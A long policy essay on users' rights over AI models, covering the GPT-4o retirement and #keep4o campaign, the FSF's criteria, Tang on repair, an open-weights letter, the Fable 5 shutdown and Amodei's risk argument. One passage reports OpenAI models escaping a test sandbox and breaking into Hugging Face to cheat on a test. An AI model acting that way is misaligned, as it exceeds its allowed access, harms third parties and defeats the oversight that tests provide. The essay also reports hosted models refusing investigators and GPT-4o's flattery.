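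| OpenAI's Model Spec (2026) | Users | Partly: within OpenAI's rules | Absent, apart from giving instructions | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic's constitution (2026) | Users | Partly: within Anthropic's rules | Absent, apart from giving instructions | Absent | Absent |

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In February 2026 a group of users asked for the weights of GPT-4o. OpenAI had released the model in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users immediately lost access. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

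Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for practical purposes, often creative or professional work, and about 27% described being attached to it as a companion. Some users objected mainly to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so at best they represent the most vocal users.

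The dispute revived in September, when ChatGPT began switching users to a different model in the middle of sensitive conversations, regardless of which model they had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the practice on 27 September. According to the campaign, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a month later that the company had no plans to retire GPT-4o and would give plenty of notice if it ever did.

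On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered improvements to personality and creative work. It said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. Business and education accounts kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. Programmers could still send requests to an older version from November 2024, but Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the version closest to ChatGPT's.

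The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) disputed the 0.1% figure, arguing that OpenAI had divided by about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. This objection is fair, because the figure does not show how popular the model was among people who could choose it. If 800 million were the right total, 0.1% would still be 800,000 people, though the number on any one day would be lower because not everyone uses ChatGPT daily.

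OpenAI also had reason to be wary of GPT-4o's effects on users, though its announcement did not mention this. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter people too much, and it later described less "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. Wu also records a November 2025 post in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. With the weights, users could have kept the model running despite the company's concerns.

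In its press release, three days before the retirement, the campaign demanded that OpenAI restore access in ChatGPT, release text-only weights for the retired models, and apologize publicly. It argued that a company that no longer wanted to look after these models should hand the weights to people who did. The campaign called GPT-4o "a public utility, not just a private asset", and its members threatened to cancel their subscriptions together. OpenAI retired the model on schedule without releasing the weights.

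Soon after the first removal, Jacqui Damore had started a petition, *Open Source GPT-4o* (Damore, 2025), which asked OpenAI to release the weights "so users can preserve & patch locally". Patching a program means altering it, so the petition covered modification as well as preservation. Damore described GPT-4o as an assistive technology, especially for neurodivergent people, and wanted users to reclaim "what we co-created". Because xAI, a rival company, had published the weights of two Grok models, Damore concluded that OpenAI withheld GPT-4o's weights only because it wanted control.

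That conclusion was hasty, because a company may also fear competitors or misuse. The petition estimated that GPT-4o has 200 to 500 billion parameters, which would take up 400 to 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. Few signatories could have run such a model at home. Damore seems to have recognised this, and offered guides to building a substitute from smaller open-weight models.

### What the petitions and posts reveal about users' wishes

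A petition to keep GPT-4o available drew far more signatures than Damore's petition for the model's weights. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* reported about 21,900 signatures on the first petition shortly after the model's retirement. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) reported 1,234 on the second as of 14 February, so the first had almost eighteen times as many. Damore's petition later reached 1,966.

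But signatures are a poor measure of demand. Another petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked only for continued access and drew 1,196 signatures, fewer than the petition for weights. Publicity probably explains much of the difference between the two access petitions and may explain part of the larger gap too. People also didn't have to choose between the petitions, since one person could sign all three.

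Wu's study is better evidence because it covers what people asked for in their own words. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and sorted them with the language model GPT-4o mini. Of these posts, 27,560 contained an explicit demand, and many contained several. Of the posts with demands, 46% included a demand for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% a demand to keep or restore access to GPT-4o, and 21% a demand to stop interventions such as switching between models. Only 976, or 3.5%, included a request for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that covers archived versions as well as model weights.

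These shares may change because Wu has begun to test the coding of people's reasons against human judgement, but not yet the coding of their demands. The coding also allowed at most two demands per post besides access, so it could have missed some passing requests for weights. But coding errors alone are unlikely to explain why posts about access outnumbered those about preservation by about twelve to one.

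The people who asked for preservation also gave different reasons from those who asked for access. About 27% of their posts appealed to public value or social ethics, and 15% to trust or a relationship with the model. Among posts that asked for access, 12% appealed to public value or social ethics, and 25% to trust or a relationship. Support for releasing the weights therefore looks more like a political position, while the demand for access came more often from personal attachment.

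These users might still welcome the weights if OpenAI offered them. Switching the model back on was the obvious remedy to ask for first, because OpenAI had done it once already and it required no equipment or skill from users. The posts are also weak evidence about AI users in general, because the hashtag attracted people who wanted to keep one particular model. Someone who wanted to retrain a chatbot to understand a rare dialect had no reason to join in.

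The campaign later took the opposite position on modification. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) proposed a paid "legacy tier" with a daily limit on use and a frozen model, and presented "No updates, no modifications" as a selling point. The group did not ask for weights in the proposal. It praised Anthropic for keeping an old model, Claude Opus 3, available to subscribers and for committing to preserve the weights of its models. Users cannot run weights that stay with the company, so only the continued service would have helped these users.

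The #keep4o users wanted to keep using GPT-4o, and having their own copy would have met this wish better than a subscription. Free software users who dislike a new version of a program can keep running the old one, and the developer cannot take it away or alter it. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw a legacy subscription tier whenever it chose. The freedoms to run and copy the model (freedoms 0 and 2 in the free software definition) would therefore have been useful to these users, even if most of them would never have modified it.

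Neither the *People-First Chatbot Bill* nor Florida's list contains even a right to continued service. Under either, OpenAI would have had to remind GPT-4o's users regularly that they were talking to a machine, but could have withdrawn the model with fifteen days' notice or none. The people in Wu's study would probably have put continued access and explanations from the provider first in a charter, and access to the model's weights much further down.

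## The case for giving AI users all four freedoms

Few of the people who protested the loss of GPT-4o asked for its weights. In the Free Software Foundation's view, OpenAI owed them the weights anyway, and much else. The foundation's argument is about the power developers have over users who can't change the software, so it doesn't depend on how many users want to change it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, reaches a similar position by asking who can repair a system when it fails.

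### Control over one's own computing

The FSF's statements on AI fit together roughly like this:

1. People should control the computing that they do.
2. They now do more and more of it with AI models.
3. To control a model, they must be able to study and change it, which requires everything that went into making it, including the training data and the means to retrain it from scratch.
4. Whoever supplies a model should therefore give its users all of this, and leave them free to share the results.

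The free software movement has argued since its beginning that the developer of a nonfree program controls its users through the program. The GNU Project calls such a program "an instrument of unjust power". Even a considerate developer holds this power, so protective rights cannot replace the four freedoms.

A model is mostly numbers rather than code, but Stallman extended the principle beyond programs in 2012. In an essay quoted in The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)*, he wrote that when a work does a practical job, "the users must have control over the job" and therefore over the work. He accepted less freedom for art and entertainment, as long as people could share the works. A chatbot fits neither category neatly, because it may translate a tenancy agreement and also make up a bedtime story. But its use for entertainment is hardly a reason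 for users to give up control over practical jobs such as the translation.

In 2025, Zoë Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz of the Free Software Foundation (FSF) presented *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. They said that machine learning was becoming a common way for people to do their computing. That describes people who use a chatbot, but not people assessed by someone else's model. If an employer ranks CVs with a model, the FSF's argument would entitle the employer to retrain it, while the applicants would have to rely on protective rights.

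The demand for training data is the most contentious part. Users of an open-weight model can already fine-tune it, but the speakers thought this was not enough because, as far as they knew, further training could not remove a bias the model had already learned. Suppose a medical model has learned from old records to underestimate how serious women's chest pain is. A doctor could fine-tune it on the cases they thought to test but might never discover the others. With access to the records, the doctor could look for the ones that caused the bias and train a new model without them.

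However, the speakers said they were not machine learning experts, and they left open whether removing a bias requires starting again. If fine-tuning can correct a model thoroughly enough, its users could control it without seeing the training data.

Hardly anyone could retrain a large language model from scratch, but the Free Software Foundation (FSF) doesn't assume that each user would. Freedoms 2 and 3 allow one capable group to do the work and pass the result to everyone else. The FSF's speakers added that language models are only one kind of machine learning, and that smaller systems often have manageable data. They wanted a standard for the next forty years, even if some current systems fail it. That is sensible for a definition, which can wait for developers to catch up, but a charter would apply to the models in use on the day it took effect.

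### The FSF's demands since 2022

The Free Software Foundation admitted in its *FSF Bulletin Spring 2022* that it had no "elegant definition" of what developers must share along with a machine learning program. It proposed to start from two ideas in the GPL: source code as the preferred form for modification, and installation information, which users need to run a changed version on a device.

On 22 October 2024, a Free Software Foundation (FSF) working group said in a preliminary statement that an application is free only if "all its training data and the related scripts for processing it" respect users' four freedoms. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the statement at length. The FSF's monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), reported the news and carried a complaint that the Open Source AI Definition did not require language models to be reproducible.

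Authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful because it was "quintessentially transformative", but sent the piracy claims to trial (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*. In March 2026, the FSF announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman for which the FSF holds a copyright.

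The Free Software Foundation (FSF) urged Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. It said that if it ever took part in a copyright lawsuit and found its licence violated, it would "request user freedom as compensation". Slashdot's headline, *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, made the announcement sound fiercer than it was.

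The FSF had little leverage. If training on a book is fair use, a developer needs no licence and so does not have to meet its copyleft conditions. The request also conflicts with other people's rights. If the training inputs include thousands of novels, giving them to every user would mean copying those novels without their authors' permission. At FOSDEM, the FSF's speakers had objected to using copyright to block the flow of information, so they might accept this, but the novelists who sued probably wouldn't.

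A month later the FSF rejected Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let developers forbid uses they consider harmful, such as surveillance and crime prediction. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the FSF's main objection, that these licences restrict users without giving them what they need to control their computing. The FSF's list of what users need matched its request to Anthropic almost item for item. The FSF preferred to reduce injustice through public support for free tools and wider use of strong copyleft licences.

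The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* raises an older, more practical objection. If developers could ban uses they disliked, one who hated spinach could license a program for processing any vegetable except spinach. People would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before starting a task, and most would probably switch to proprietary systems instead.

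Such a charter right could not depend on the user's purpose. A police force retraining a model to predict crime would have the same right as a teacher retraining it to speak better Welsh. At FOSDEM, someone asked whether the FSF's criteria would cover environmental damage and was told that even a restriction that benefited the world would make an application nonfree. The police force would still have to obey the law, because a free licence removes only the developer's restrictions.

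The FSF has treated all of this as work in progress. In 2025 its speakers had no deadline for the criteria but did not expect them to take years. Final criteria had not appeared by May 2026, when the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page still described the foundation as "currently working on freedom in machine learning applications". The directory assessed only the software in such applications, not their data or models.

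### Applications that may stay nonfree

In its preliminary statement of 2024, the FSF conceded that a developer may have "valid moral reasons" for withholding training data, such as personal medical data. It would still call such an application nonfree, but using it could be excusable for a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. This applied only if the application's software was free and users received the application in a form that let them train it further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

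By the following year the FSF seemed less sure. In the abstract for their talk, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Siewicz and Kooyman promised to discuss applications that "could have ethical reasons to remain nonfree", but their slides listed the matter as an open question. An audience member raised a harder case than medical records. A system that detects images of child sexual abuse has to learn from such images, and nobody could ethically publish them. The speakers conceded that a nonfree system might be justifiable here, but they didn't want to give developers an easy excuse and hoped that a strict standard would lead someone to a better design.

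In the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a reply from the Open Source Initiative's side argued that the two organisations held very similar positions, because the FSF had admitted that something could be nonfree but ethically acceptable. This goes too far, since the FSF still refuses to call the diagnostic system free. In its April 2026 summary, reposted in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), it also described any software licence that denies users their freedom as "by definition nonfree and unethical". That statement is compatible with its admission if the reason for withholding freedom matters, because a developer who withholds medical records is protecting patients, whereas one who forbids crime prediction is imposing a view on users.

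But if patients' privacy can outweigh users' claim to training data, the exception is hard to confine to medicine, because general chatbots learn from web pages full of personal details. The FSF can call these chatbots nonfree without breaching anyone's privacy, whereas a legal duty to publish would force the provider to expose the data or withdraw the model. A strict division between free and nonfree therefore works much better as a label than as the basis for a legal duty.

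The FSF's conditions for excusable use may be more helpful to someone drafting a charter. They describe a smaller right, to free software and a model that users can retrain, without the original data.

### Audrey Tang on repair

Audrey Tang's *Software Freedom as Civic Care*, a talk given in Oxford in May 2026, focuses more on maintenance than on individual control. For Tang, the morally serious question about a system is "whether the people who inherit it can still repair it", and the four freedoms are the means of repair. For example, they let people keep an old version running on hardware the vendor has abandoned and build on each other's fixes.

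Tang worked on Siri with a team at Apple for six years and says the engineers cared deeply about whether it understood a grandmother in Taipei. If it didn't, she could only complain and hope a later release would help. Tang argues that a company's good intentions do not give its users any way to fix problems themselves.

The most detailed example is Tang's own family. Tang's father had been asking ChatGPT about his medical needs, and it began to suggest what Tang calls fantastical treatments. The family instead set up a local assistant in a group chat, where the others could follow his questions. It failed several times, and they used a backup model to repair it. Tang's brother was also setting up DwarfStar 4 for the family. Tang was working on this system with the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo to run a large model on a small computer at home. Users mark its answers as good or bad, and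 within minutes it produces a correction that they can apply mid-conversation and undo if it doesn't work.

Tang points out that people who rent a model can steer it only as far as the vendor permits. The family's experience illustrates this well, but it is weak evidence that modifying a model made the father safer. Much of the benefit may have come from relatives reading along in the chat, which they could also have done with a hosted model. This family also had at least two experienced programmers.

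The example supports a smaller right than the FSF's. Steering of this kind usually adjusts a model's internal calculations as it produces a reply, which requires the weights and control of the inference code but no training data. Tang asks for more than the weights, but the additions differ from the FSF's. They include the tests developers use to judge whether a model is working and a "repair protocol" that settles who must fix a fault, how and by when. Tang also wants communities to be able to refuse a vendor's updates, which is close to what many of GPT-4o's users wanted.

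Tang accepts that open repair has its own dangers. An attacker spent two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, and then put a back door into the tool. Another developer, Andres Freund, caught it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than expected. Tang concludes that a project can safely let strangers contribute only where somebody can quickly notice a bad change and reverse it.

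### Taking a modified model elsewhere

Few people have a system like DwarfStar 4 at home, so many who want to modify a model will have to do it on someone else's server. Stallman considered this in a mailing-list discussion about improving free neural networks. His correspondent feared that people might need a shared server, like ChatGPT, where training the model and using it would be hard to separate. Stallman replied that users who couldn't move their work off such a server would be "in effect prisoners" of it, and that whoever kept them there would be tempted to mistreat them. He thought it crucial that users be able to copy their modified versions to any other platform that could run them.

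The rule would be much more demanding for a proprietary model. A provider can store a fine-tuned variant as a small set of adjustments to the original weights, and these are useless without the original. In Stallman's discussion the original was free, so users could take both. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-5 on OpenAI's servers could leave with a working model only if OpenAI also handed over GPT-5, or a complete variant that revealed almost as much. A charter clause based on Stallman's rule would therefore require companies that offer fine-tuning to release their weights, and the easiest way to comply would be to stop offering it.

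### What developers owe and what a charter may compel

Even if the FSF is right that developers wrong their users by withholding a model, that alone doesn't justify a charter that forces them to hand it over, because people have many moral duties that no law enforces. The FSF's own methods mostly reflect this difference between moral and legal duties. It urges developers to share, tells users to avoid nonfree software, and enforces licences against people who chose to build on copyleft work.

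One reply is that people expect the law to deal with unjust power. If a developer's position resembles a landlord's, users shouldn't have to rely on the developer's conscience. But the law usually limits a landlord's power by giving tenants protections such as notice and repairs, and the landlord keeps the house. To justify compulsory publication, a defender of the FSF's view has to show that similar protections for users would leave developers with too much power.

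The Free Software Foundation argued in 2022 that nobody can truly enforce regulations on a nonfree system, because without access to the source code, an organisation "ends up policing its own actions". If this were correct, even a purely protective charter would need freedom 1 to work. The argument seems too strong, because a regulator can inspect a system in confidence, just as a food inspector can enter a kitchen without publishing the recipes. The White House Blueprint recommended something similar for independent evaluators.

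The objection to compulsion is much weaker when the right is only a liberty. If a charter only stopped providers from punishing people who modify a model they already have, providers would lose only their power over other people's copies. The FSF's November 2024 newsletter recommended an article by Cory Doctorow on a similar problem with powered wheelchairs and glucose monitors, which US copyright law often bars their users from altering. A wheelchair user who wants to adjust the software can object to that law without claiming that the manufacturer owes them anything more.

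Tang proposes making the four freedoms the default, a position between persuasion and compulsion, and says that "anyone breaking the default should justify breaking it". A hospital could cite its patients' privacy, while a company that simply preferred to withhold its weights would have to explain why. Tang thinks policymakers would welcome this because they would not have to arbitrate between rival AI companies. But they would still have to decide which justifications were good enough, and most companies would probably offer the same two, the cost of developing the model and the danger of misuse.

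## The case for open weights without a duty to publish

Many supporters of open models want developers to be free to release weights and everyone else to be free to run and adapt them, but would let companies keep their weights private. People who use a hosted model would therefore gain nothing new.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, is the main statement of this view. Its signatories were trying to prevent federal restrictions rather than write a charter, which explains much of what they asked for.

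### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July.

US companies were already turning to cheap Chinese models, and Kimi revived plans within the Trump administration to stop them from doing so. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List the year before, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability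 for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

In the week of the letter, the administration defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot's Kimi, but its signatories had good reason to worry that measures against Chinese labs would remove some of the best open models from the American market.

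### The letter's arguments

The signatories begin with the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who wanted developers everywhere to be able to "study, modify, and improve software". Stallman started this movement, though nobody called it open source until 1998. The signatories value it because open-source software now supports most of the internet and much of the US government's work. They leave out Stallman's concern with developers' power over users.

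The history of free licences supports allowing owners to release weights better than it supports forcing them to, because those licences always needed a willing owner. Applying that history to models also assumes that weights are enough like source code. The Open Source Initiative disputes this because weights alone leave out the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the initiative's definition requires.

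The economic arguments are about access and competition. Businesses, universities and public institutions can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. A hospital could sort its appointment letters with a small, cheap model and save an expensive one for harder work. Open weights also let many companies offer the same model, so they have to compete on price and service. Concentration is a concern because three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), though its author works for Reflection, one of the companies that signed the letter.

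The argument about customer control comes closest to the FSF's position. Organisations want to keep their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid being locked into one provider. A law firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can move the result to another host, a freedom Stallman thought all users should have.

The signatories concede a lot on security. "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control," they write, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

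They had a good example from earlier that month. During a security test, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to cheat on the test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate, hosted models refused to analyse the attack because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without any sensitive data leaving its own systems.

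The investigators benefited from a model whose provider could not refuse them. But providers could also relax their safeguards for security teams they have vetted, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. One investigation cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Uren opposes a ban but expects people to strip the safeguards from capable open models and misuse them.

The inability to recall weights would also have protected the #keep4o campaigners. A charter cannot easily give users this protection and still let a developer withdraw a dangerous model.

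### Who signed and what they stood to gain

Nvidia's first-day copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the list later passed 270, with Amazon among them. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position instead.

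Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, so it gains from every new model that finds users. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run the same models, and companies that build applications want cheap models. The investor Bill Gurley applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, saying open weights compete with its business.

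OpenAI and Google are harder to explain this way, because they mostly sell access to closed models. But they gave up very little by signing. The letter would not have required OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, for example. The late signatures are therefore stronger evidence that the letter requires little than that the industry is enthusiastic about openness.

These interests help explain why the arguments stop short of a duty to publish, though they do not make the arguments wrong. Most signatories would benefit from other companies' open models, and many would lose money if they had to publish their own. The title of Scott (2026), *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, is a criticism that seems fair for closed models, because the letter would leave their owners with all the power they have now.

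### The Fable 5 shutdown

Six weeks before the letter, the US government had shown how quickly people can lose a hosted model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the US and those employed by Anthropic. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

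The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had been shown revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It obeyed, but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access. In return, the company agreed to report malicious activity and to cooperate on security protocols for future models. DW reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

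OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o, so a charter that guaranteed continued service might have prevented the retirement. That guarantee would not have helped Fable's users, because Anthropic wanted to keep the model running and the government forbade it. People who run a downloaded model are in a stronger position, because a government could make it illegal to use the file but could not switch it off remotely.

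In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) argued that the order could undermine the administration's plan to export American AI, because foreign governments were already frustrated with American technology. The day after the shutdown, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2, and its shares rose by 33%. The company cited the order as proof that people could not rely on American models.

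The shutdown is still limited evidence for open weights. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A business that wanted protection from another shutdown would need a capable model on its own servers, but that model might be GLM-5.2 rather than Fable, so the business would not need a right to Fable's weights. A government alarmed enough to suspend Fable would also presumably have stopped Anthropic from publishing it. Open weights would therefore protect users against such orders only if the law also protected publication.

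### Activists under authoritarian rule

The letter's examples are mostly firms and public institutions. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, begins with a dissident alone at her laptop, planning the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read what she types. Her government can then demand it, or a spy or dishonest employee can steal it. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI at the Human Rights Foundation, adds that hosted services generally require a credit card from a bank they trust, which excludes billions of people. Running a model on her own laptop avoids both problems.

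Gladstein admits that this is only partly possible today, because models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants activists need. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) recommends private services that run open-weight models for people without expensive computers. The dissident would then have to trust a company again, but she could choose one outside her government's reach. If that company failed her, she could find the same model elsewhere.

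Most of this argument concerns running a model rather than changing it. Modification matters when the model is censored, and many of the best open-weight models come from China, whose government requires chatbots to follow its political line. A Chinese activist might need a version that somebody abroad has retrained to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Lee's example uses DeepSeek Uncensored, whose name suggests it was modified in this way. Activists could therefore depend on the freedom to share modified versions (freedom 3) even if they never modify a model themselves.

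Gladstein goes too far in writing that "no one can stop you from downloading a local model", since China blocked Hugging Face in 2023. Friends can still pass a model around on a memory stick. A regime that jails protesters is unlikely to respect a charter for AI users. The dissident depends much more on the law in the countries where developers work, because she can only copy a model that someone was free to publish. Her case is a strong reason for those countries not to ban open weights, though the people who benefit most may live outside any charter's jurisdiction.

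At a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July, the digital rights organisation Access Now said that people need "agency" most of all, which goes further than continued access to models. It called for alternatives to the approach of "a handful of companies" and urged poorer regions and medium-sized powers to pool their resources. In October, *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) described initiatives that show how openness can increase people's agency over AI.

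Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. In another of its examples, farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. Projects like these need freedom to build and adapt models, but they don't need OpenAI to publish its weights.

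### What the letter would support in a charter

The letter's signatories write about organisations and customers, and never use the word "users". They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". In Hohfeld's terms, they want to keep a liberty to publish, run and adapt weights, but they do not propose that anyone should have a claim to a particular model.

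The case for open weights supports a charter clause that stops governments from banning models just because their weights are open. Such a clause would add to current American policy. In August the White House adopted a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models, and nothing in it is to be read as restricting open models after their release. But according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the scheme and had not decided what to do about Chinese models. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It could still do so, and users who relied on those models would have no right to object.

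Anyone drafting a clause would have to decide what counts as a ban. The Just Security article proposed that the government allow any model, open or closed, onto the market only after it passes tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A signatory could accept this proposal or call it premature, since the letter does not define "premature".

A clause against bans would also leave private restrictions in place. Meta signed the letter even though its Llama licence limits what people may do with the model. To protect a student who retrains a model in violation of the developer's terms, a charter needs an argument about the developer's power, such as the FSF's.

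The signatories say little against a duty to publish, probably because nobody in Washington was proposing one. Mozilla's example of a Māori broadcaster suggests an argument they could have made. The broadcaster uses a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them, and a duty to publish everything would override that choice. This is a good reason to exempt the broadcaster, but OpenAI could not easily use it to justify withholding GPT-4o's weights.

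Without such a duty, the value of the liberty depends on what developers choose to release. They have lately been generous, and Mozilla estimated in September that open models were about four months behind closed ones. But Uren quotes Z.ai's product director as saying that it is necessary to be open "right now" for people to use its models, and reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, users could still modify the models they had, but those would gradually fall behind. The public investment that the signatories request is a partial remedy. Public institutions developed Switzerland's Apertus, for example, without any company having to give up a model.

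## The case against a general right to modify

Hardly anyone has argued directly against a right for users to modify AI models, probably because so few people have proposed one. But two arguments from other debates count against it. One is that some models are too dangerous for anyone to release. The other is that people are safer when the company behind a chatbot controls it and has to pay for the harm it does. Developers also want to recover their costs and keep their methods secret, but that is an objection to a duty to publish, not to modification.

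### Dario Amodei on dangerous capabilities

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter in defence of open weights, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and writes that Anthropic has never advocated one. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

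Amodei worries about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that have serious alignment problems, meaning roughly that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks such models may be more dangerous with open weights, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. If a customer asks a hosted model for help with culturing a virus, the provider can notice, close the account and tighten its filters, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away without the developer knowing.

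The letter's signatories had argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that this works in biology. A capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas a defence takes years even when a government hurries, as the United States did with its Covid-19 vaccine programme. He thinks open release is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, though he doesn't claim to know that it does. He wants mandatory tests before release to settle the question for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he welcomes proposals to exempt weaker ones. He adds that the testing would have to be global, with China taking part, to be effective.

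### What his view implies for users

Amodei does not discuss users' rights, but his view seems to leave users free to modify any released model that has passed the tests or was too weak to need them. They would have no claim to the strongest models, and if a model failed the tests, nobody could lawfully give them its weights. He also does not suggest that developers owe anyone the weights of a harmless model.

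This would still allow a great deal. GPT-4o would probably count as a weaker model by now, so the danger of weapons is a poor reason for OpenAI to withhold it. Only a broad test of alignment would catch its known faults, which were flattery and a tendency to make people rely on it. Anthropic's old Claude Opus 3 is a similar case. If it has no dangerous capabilities, its weights would be a public good by Amodei's reasoning, and Anthropic must have a reason other than safety for withholding them.

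The same model could also pass the test as a hosted service but fail it as a download. Someone testing a hosted model can count the provider's filters and monitoring as protection, but someone testing an open-weight model has to assume that people will remove its safeguards. The programmer Iaso (2026) argued in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that Anthropic's proposals amount to a ban on open weights. The charge doesn't fit the weaker models that Amodei would exempt. It could turn out to be true of the most capable models, unless developers find a way to make released weights safer, and Amodei mentions promising research on this.

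He also leaves open whether a modified model would need another test. A new test seems pointless if a hobbyist trains an approved model on recipes, but if a group trains it on virology papers, the old result is little evidence of what it can now do. Testing every modification would end most amateur work, while testing none would make the original test easy to evade. A sensible compromise might be for the first test to include attempts to add dangerous skills as well as remove safeguards.

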